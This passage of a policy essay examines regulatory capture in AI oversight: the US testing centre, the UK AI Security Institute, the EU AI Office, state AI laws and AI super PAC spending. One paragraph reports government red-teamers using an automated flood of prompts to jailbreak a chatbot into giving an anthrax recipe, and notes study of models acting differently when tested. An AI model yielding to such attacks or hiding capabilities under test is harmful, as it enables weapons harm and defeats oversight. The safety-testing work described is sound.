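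Under Trump, the most influential arrivals were investors. Sacks, a co-founder of Craft Ventures, became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, and Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz to be its senior adviser on AI policy. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. In 2025, the White House gave Sacks waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI while keeping some holdings. A waiver makes the work legal but doesn't remove the official's financial interest in the policy.

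Sacks gave up the czar's job in March 2026, and Krishnan also stepped down that year. Sacks made his call to Trump about the stricter order two months after leaving the job, and he now sits on the president's technology advisory council. Rules about holding a government job did little to limit his influence, which came from his access to the president.

### Capture, political control or neglect

The scrapped order of May 2026 is the best evidence for industry capture. Sacks, who has a background in technology investment, reportedly persuaded the president to drop a review that would have delayed new models. He has also warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, and he may have opposed the review simply because he believed that. No published account shows that a company asked him to intervene, or that the order would have done the public more good than harm. His success was also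 brief, since the order Trump signed in June was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing.

The industry is also divided, so a claim of "capture by industry" leaves open which companies benefited. In July Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. An investor in many small firms may want cheap open models and few checks, while a company that already works with government testers may prefer to keep those checks.

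OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the center's power and publicly called for it to get more money and support. This is evidence against the idea that the leading companies simply wanted the center weakened, but it doesn't show that they wanted a strict regulator. The center cannot block a release, and companies had reason to fear that security agencies would be more likely to slow them down. A favorable government test also helps reassure customers. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably want testers who are competent and well funded but have no power over it. Stigler's theory suggests looking for a barrier to competitors, but a voluntary test does little to keep anyone out of the market. That could change if Congress gave the center a role in licensing the auditors that frontier companies must use, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft would.

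Burns's removal is hard to explain as capture by the industry as a whole, because the administration seems to have rejected him for his ties to Anthropic, one of the industry's leading companies. There is no evidence that a rival of Anthropic asked for his removal, though one might have welcomed it. If the reports are right, the administration was punishing a company that had defied it. The removal could still do the center serious harm, because researchers may be reluctant to leave well-paid jobs if they could lose the new one within a week over a former employer's quarrel with the president.

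Neglect by senior officials would explain the center's $10 million budget and its months without a permanent director. Congress is also partly responsible for the budget and for the lack of a statute. But neglect doesn't explain why officials would order the center to take down a notice, stop its reports and send three of its leaders to the White House.

Political control explains those decisions best, although officials in the administration had different aims. Cairncross wanted security officials to have more say over testing, Sacks wanted less testing whoever ran it, and some of their colleagues resented Cairncross for duplicating work the center already did. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom were on the losing side, but several news organizations have published consistent accounts, and the public record confirms the vacancies and the missing notice.

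The companies can still benefit from decisions they did not ask for. If the centre finds a dangerous flaw in an American model and the White House keeps the report secret, the developer avoids bad publicity, whatever the reason for the secrecy.

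## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office: hiring from AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government launched in November 2023, tests the most capable AI models but has no regulatory power. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also examines these models and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break those rules.

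AISI and the EU AI Office need skills that are rare outside frontier AI companies. They may depend on those companies for experienced recruits, for their staff's next jobs and for permission to test models. AISI's need for permission is the best documented dependency, because its director acknowledged in September 2026 that the institute had not received one of Anthropic's newest models.

### Why testers need experience, and what it costs

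In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the experts used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star. A less skilled team might have stopped at the refusal and reported that the safeguards worked. AISI also measures how well models carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and studies whether models behave differently when they recognize a test.

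People learn much of the expertise needed to oversee AI companies by building and securing large models, which only a few companies do. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian research institute Mila, says this expertise is "almost entirely within the private sector entities being regulated". That slightly overstates the case. For example, Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

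Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff can earn at most £145,000 a year. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Someone who leaves a job paying £1 million a year to spend two years at AISI forgoes at least £1.7 million before tax.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could afford to pay somewhat more. It puts its funding at £66 million a year, and paying 100 people £145,000 each would take less than a quarter of that. But paying them £1 million each would cost £100 million, so the institute has to attract people who will accept a large pay cut. Some of them describe the job as a "tour of duty", and most people who take it on those terms will eventually need another job.

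By March 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times the staff of the American testing center, whose annual appropriation is only $10 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had asked for an increase and called it "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Its support, like OpenAI's support for the American center, doesn't show that companies want a tester with the power to stop a release.

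### Former company staff and a former investor

Several of AISI's research leaders have come from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. She also advised the prime minister on AI, so she had a say in both the testing and the policy that followed from it.

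The institute's leaders have had different backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, the founder of a company that helped people with their household bills, took over when Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer, had spent a decade in government departments, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

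Companies may also have influenced what AISI chose to test. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him how fast the technology was advancing. It concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people, dangers that AI companies often discuss. Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts this sort of agreement between officials and companies. But Britain's security agencies have their own reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, so the agreement doesn't show that the companies set the agenda.

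Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who cofounded the institute and chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion in May 2026. A stake worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation would have grown to up to $22.5 million, before dilution from new shares. After the sale, Hogarth no longer stood to profit from his stake if the institute's tests favored Anthropic. David Sacks, by contrast, kept some of his holdings under waivers while he shaped AI policy at the White House.

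Officials who sell their shares in a former employer can still have friends there and feel loyal to former colleagues. In its public description of itself, AISI presents its leaders' time at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a strength but does not say whether they recuse themselves from testing those companies' models. A full conflict-of-interest policy would also have to cover any shares that technical staff earned in earlier jobs.

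### Moves to AI companies

The best-known moves from British AI policy to a company involve advisers and politicians rather than testers. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped shape the taskforce that became AISI and prepared the 2023 summit at which Sunak announced the institute. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford would run its international affairs (Free Times, *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs*, 2026). Sunak has also taken a position at Anthropic. In May 2026 he said that AI companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

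At first Clifford planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned from ARIA on September 6.

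McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, told the committee how officials had handled the conflict. They learned on July 31 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company. He was therefore not under these restrictions during any talks he had with Anthropic before July 31. The minister let him stay on as interim chair until November 6. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

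These rules applied to ARIA, not to AISI. Britain also has Business Appointment Rules, which require former ministers to seek advice before taking certain jobs. Michelle Donelan, the former minister in charge of AISI's parent department, asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments about a job advising on online safety at the consultancy Fullbrook Strategies. The committee's *Advice letter* noted a "clear overlap" with her former responsibilities. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether the government would review its rules on moves to technology companies.

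AISI's own senior staff have mostly moved to roles outside AI companies. Irving, who in *Reflections on AISI* called it his favorite job so far, planned to leave to start a nonprofit research organization in California. Leung stepped back for personal reasons, became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Less senior researchers may have joined companies with less publicity. But the known cases are weak evidence that AISI's testers are lenient toward future employers, and Clifford's move doesn't show that he favored Anthropic beforehand.

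### Permission to test

AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it, and its agreements with the major developers are voluntary. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described work with AISI and the American center to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws.

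By September this had changed, and Anthropic did not give AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1. It said that only some US organizations could use the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The White House national cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. So AISI needs a company's agreement to get its newest models and, in practice, may now need the US government's too.

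AISI lost only part of its access. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with companies. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list them all. He added, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

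No published account suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to punish AISI for something it had reported. The company told AISI that nobody outside the United States had the model. Still, officials at AISI now know how quickly they can lose access, and that knowledge could affect what they publish even if no company threatens them.

The British government has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new national biosecurity program up to £200 million in model credits and access. The government budgeted £165 million for the program. The program is separate from AISI, but a public dispute over a bad test result could put the companies' support at risk.

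### Unwelcome findings

AISI has nevertheless reported problems that companies would probably have preferred to keep quiet. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Davies's team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

AISI's tests of safeguards are better evidence of its independence than its reports of dangerous capabilities. AISI published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A report that a model is dangerously good at hacking can support the company's claim to have built something remarkable, but a report that the model's safeguards fail suggests that the company did a poor job.

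In late November AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It said current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. At Burnham's request, AISI published the warning as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter shows that AISI will criticize the industry's methods in public. But leading figures in AI had already given similar warnings, so the letter is weaker evidence of this than a bad result for a particular company's model would be.

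AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with some government agencies and companies. It also tells developers about weaknesses so that they can fix them. Some secrecy is reasonable, as at the American center, but outsiders cannot tell how much AISI leaves out. Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and received no confirmation until September, when AISI offered a date on which members would be away. The institute changed directors in between, which may explain the delay.

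### Legal powers and a shortage of specialists in Brussels

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that AISI lacks. The Commission can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose model and require access to the model to evaluate it. It can also order the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the company refuses access or supplies misleading information.

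These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Before then, European officials also depended on companies to offer them access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was helping the Commission.

The new powers do not remove the dependence entirely. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a company offers only to American organizations. Officials also have to know which documents to request and whether the answers make sense.

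The AI Office is short of people who can enforce the rules for AI models. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Forkast, a trade news site, has since put the total at roughly 165. The two units that enforce those rules had 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) was still advertising for an assistant whose tasks could include helping to recruit enforcement staff.

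Recent AI Office posts paid between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" with what AI specialists can earn. AISI's pay comes closer, with a maximum of about $195,000 before tax.

Technology specialists recruited through a European Commission (2026) call may design and run tests for the dangers of general-purpose models and investigate companies that may have broken the law. This work requires considerable expertise. The Office has been hiring for its enforcement units on contracts, and contract agents generally serve for at most six years, according to a European Commission (2026) vacancy notice. Career officials can stay until retirement, but a contract agent who investigates an AI company this year will generally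 have to find another job by 2032. AI companies will be among the obvious employers. The studies of SEC lawyers and patent examiners suggest that the prospect of such jobs could make contract agents work harder on most cases but be more lenient towards a few firms.

The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. These experts could fill gaps in the staff, but they come from the same small pool of specialists, and some may also want to work for the developers.

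A shortage of experts lets industry influence regulators in a different way, which von Knebel calls information capture. A company can overwhelm officials with technical detail or show them only favorable evidence, and officials who cannot check it will tend to accept the company's account. Some inspectors at the Minerals Management Service could not check what companies told them.

The Commission has faced complaints about industry's role in its AI policy before. An expert group wrote ethics guidelines for it, but only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. But the guidelines were not binding, and the episode is little evidence of how the AI Office treats companies now that it can fine them.

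### Whether former employees make stricter overseers

A former employee knows what tests a company runs before a release and which results it tends to leave out of its published reports. Suppose a developer tells the government that a stronger safeguard would take six months to build. An official who has built one may know that two weeks is enough, while an official without that experience would probably have to accept the company's estimate. Former employees may also have less respect for a famous laboratory than outsiders do.

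AISI's record is consistent with this argument. Its research leaders included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it broke the safeguards of both companies' models. In the small SEC sample, lawyers from private firms were no softer than their colleagues. Expertise signalling would also give former employees who want to go back a reason to be strict. However, von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became friendlier towards it in their last year in office.

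But AISI has no comparable team without former company employees, so its results don't show that those employees caused its success. Knowing what to ask also helps less when the company can refuse to answer. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both may be true if companies share only some of their methods, but either way the companies decide what AISI sees. An AI Office official with the same experience could demand the documents, and the company would risk a fine by withholding them. Company experience would therefore be more useful at the AI Office, where the pay makes it harder to recruit people who have it.

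A better test would compare how the same people treat different companies, as the study of patent examiners did. If testers who once worked at Google DeepMind found fewer weaknesses in Gemini than their colleagues did, but just as many in other companies' models, loyalty would be a likely explanation. AISI could make this comparison possible by recording which people on each test used to work for the developer.

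## Campaign money and lobbying over AI laws

A regulator can enforce only the duties that legislators have written into law. An industry that persuades legislators to leave a duty out has less need to influence the regulator later. Employers fighting the ergonomics standard faced an existing regulator, OSHA, and had to return to Congress year after year to restrain it. AI companies and their investors have started earlier, while legislators are still deciding what regulators will be allowed to do.

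### What California and New York left out

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee these developers.

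OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August legislators made several of them, dropping the new office and limiting the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out large, expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

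A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require shutdown controls or outside audits. Newsom evidently accepted size as a test once the duties were lighter, so the burden on companies may have mattered more to him in 2024 than his veto message suggests. But a rough threshold is also easier to defend in a disclosure law than in one that creates liability.

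New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, co-wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
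| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The amendments cut the maximum first fine for a company with $500 million in revenue from 2 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent, but they also created an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

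*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI influenced both states' transparency laws. The company's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar rules in a few large states become a national standard without action by Congress. This is good evidence of industry influence, but harm to the public is harder to show. The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, and nobody yet knows whether the ban on risky releases would have stopped a dangerous model.

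### Federal attempts to override state laws

Much of the industry prefers preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected one attempt at this on July 1, 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were promoting new preemption language by November.

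President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel a state law.

But states may weaken their AI laws without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the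 old law when he signed it and Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

The main proposal in Congress has become steadily more favorable to the states. The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which included $100 million for the federal testing center, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

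In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. For example, if federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, the July bill would override the state's deadline, while Trahan's outline would keep it.

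The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes would follow. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that rules can conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so, and small businesses can least afford to resolve such conflicts. That supports a single rule on age checks more than it supports overriding the RAISE Act, which doesn't apply to small businesses.

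Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) reports that the National Governors Association proposed a similar split in November, with support from both parties.

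### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the largest network of AI super PACs. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

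The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, attacked candidates who favored strict rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have given heavily to both networks, according to Duong's *big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*.

Public First, founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News reviewed the records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

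*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit could not be used on elections. Such a condition may have little effect. If a group has $40 million that it can use only for lobbying and research and another $40 million without conditions, it can pay for all of its lobbying with the restricted money and spend the unrestricted money on campaigns.

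### Why the totals differ

Estimates of how much Leading the Future raised range from about $80 million to more than $140 million. The highest figure comes from the network itself and covers its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", so it may include unpaid pledges. Scripps News gives $125 million. Writer Molly White's political spending tracker, published by Citation Needed, listed $80.8 million for the network's three main committees this fall.

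At the end of 2025 the network claimed $70 million in cash, but the figures NOTUS took from the three committees' filings add up to only about $50 million. Build American AI, a nonprofit in the network that does not have to disclose its donors, may have held the rest.

The spending totals differ too. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, while White's tracker shows $37.3 million in independent expenditures. Independent expenditures pay for ads and other efforts to elect or defeat a candidate without coordinating with a campaign, and groups must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Other counts support the lower figure. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network spent $27.4 million on primaries, and Stan reports about $10 million for the general election. The other $17 million or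 so may include issue campaigns, overhead and spending on state races, such as more than $2 million for ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Public First's own count of its spending, over $63 million, also seems to include more than independent expenditures in federal races. White's tracker shows $79 million for all AI super PACs, which leaves only about $42 million for Public First and everyone else after subtracting Leading the Future's share. The FEC figures are therefore better for comparing spending on candidates, but they understate how much money the two networks control.

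Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th District, where the Democratic primary was the main contest. Leading the Future made him its first target. One of its first ads attacked him for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Another praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

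Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Sledge found that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. The attack ads may have hurt Bores, but his defeat is weak evidence that money can defeat regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and the super PAC supporting Bores spent far more than the one opposing him.

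Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

### Wins in safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in 2026, and 41 of them won. Public First backed 17, and ten won. Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which may partly explain its higher win rate. Only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis shortly before the vote.

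Most of the candidates a group backs can win without its money changing any result. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. To show that the money mattered, someone would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who did not receive it.

Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham keep a Senate seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The group's Republican arm also spent over $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

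These defeats don't show that the ads were useless either, because Democrats won across the country that night. The Republicans whom Public First supported also did poorly. Only 44 percent of all outside money in general elections backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, a tracker based on FEC filings.

Public First's winners could matter more than their number suggests because they include Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future can rely less on some of its winners. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails", and Donalds endorsed state AI rules after accepting the network's help.

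### How a threat could work without winning

A super PAC can influence legislators without spending money against them. Legislators who saw what happened to Bores may each decide that sponsoring a strict AI bill isn't worth the risk. Running an $8 million campaign against each of 100 legislators would cost $800 million, but the network needs to attack only a few and keep enough money to make the threat to the rest believable. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million.

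In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project and opposes the network, says it tried to "intimidate" lawmakers. Her account is partisan but consistent with the Fairshake model. Sherrod Brown, a crypto critic, lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after the crypto industry spent $40 million on the race. When he ran again in 2026, he seemed to soften his position and said crypto had "a role" in the economy, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Fairshake still spent $56.5 million against him, but he won. His softer tone suggests the first campaign may have affected him, though his victory makes future threats less frightening.

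Voters can also deter legislators from weakening AI bills. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that successful Democrats in several states campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. Weakening an AI bill to avoid attack ads could now lose a legislator more votes than the ads would.

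The best evidence that the attacks on Bores deterred other legislators would be sponsors withdrawing from bills after the attacks began, especially sponsors who expected difficult primaries. Without such evidence, deterrence and honest doubt about a bill are both plausible explanations for legislators' caution.

It is easier to block a law than to pass one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have at least 56. Leading the Future's allies could therefore stop federal AI regulation with 41 senators. But they would need 60 votes to pass a law that overrides the states, so a deadlock would let New York and California keep regulating.

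### What two studies of AI lobbying found

Donations may not be the industry's main source of influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, before these AI super PACs existed, about 15 ways industry might shape policy. Experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. In nine, they described companies withholding information or releasing it selectively.

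Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. One of them recalled that Andreessen Horowitz had promised in 2023 to support like-minded candidates, and said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the firm may have started influencing legislators before it spent anything on AI campaigns.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly that its influence would lead to weak rules or none. These are informed opinions, but the number of experts who mentioned a method doesn't measure how much influence it has. The researchers did not choose experts at random, and they did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a list of methods, which may have prompted some of the answers.

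Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They identified 249 instances of 27 methods, including lobbying, ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that experts on the subject had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

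The results depended heavily on which articles the researchers used. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Reuters covers lobbying when it is news, so its stories cannot be used to measure how often lobbying happens.

The categories also left a lot to judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and at first they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of the 249 instances are at best evidence of industry action. They don't show that a policy changed or that the public lost anything.

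### Do safety-minded companies want to shut out competitors?

Some investors make the opposite accusation, that companies asking for AI rules want to use them against competitors. In 2023 Andreessen compared some AI executives to bootleggers, who profited from Prohibition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Their argument follows Stigler's theory that established firms seek regulation to keep rivals out.

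The accusers have interests of their own, though this doesn't make their accusations false. The entry *reverse regulatory capture* on the website LessWrong uses that phrase for companies that allege capture in order to defeat a rule. Wei and colleagues also question whether such accusations are sincere when they serve a company's interests, and cite Andreessen as an example.

The charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger if an established AI company had lobbied against exempting small developers. The closest known example is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful AI models. Licensing can keep competitors out, although Altman also said the rules should not burden small companies. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require a license.

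The thresholds in the state laws count against the charge that these laws keep out newcomers. A startup with $20 million in revenue has few or no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, while Anthropic and OpenAI are subject to all of them. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought the idea of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. Spending $5 million to comply with a law would add only half a percent to the cost of such a run, and the cost of computing is a far bigger obstacle to newcomers.

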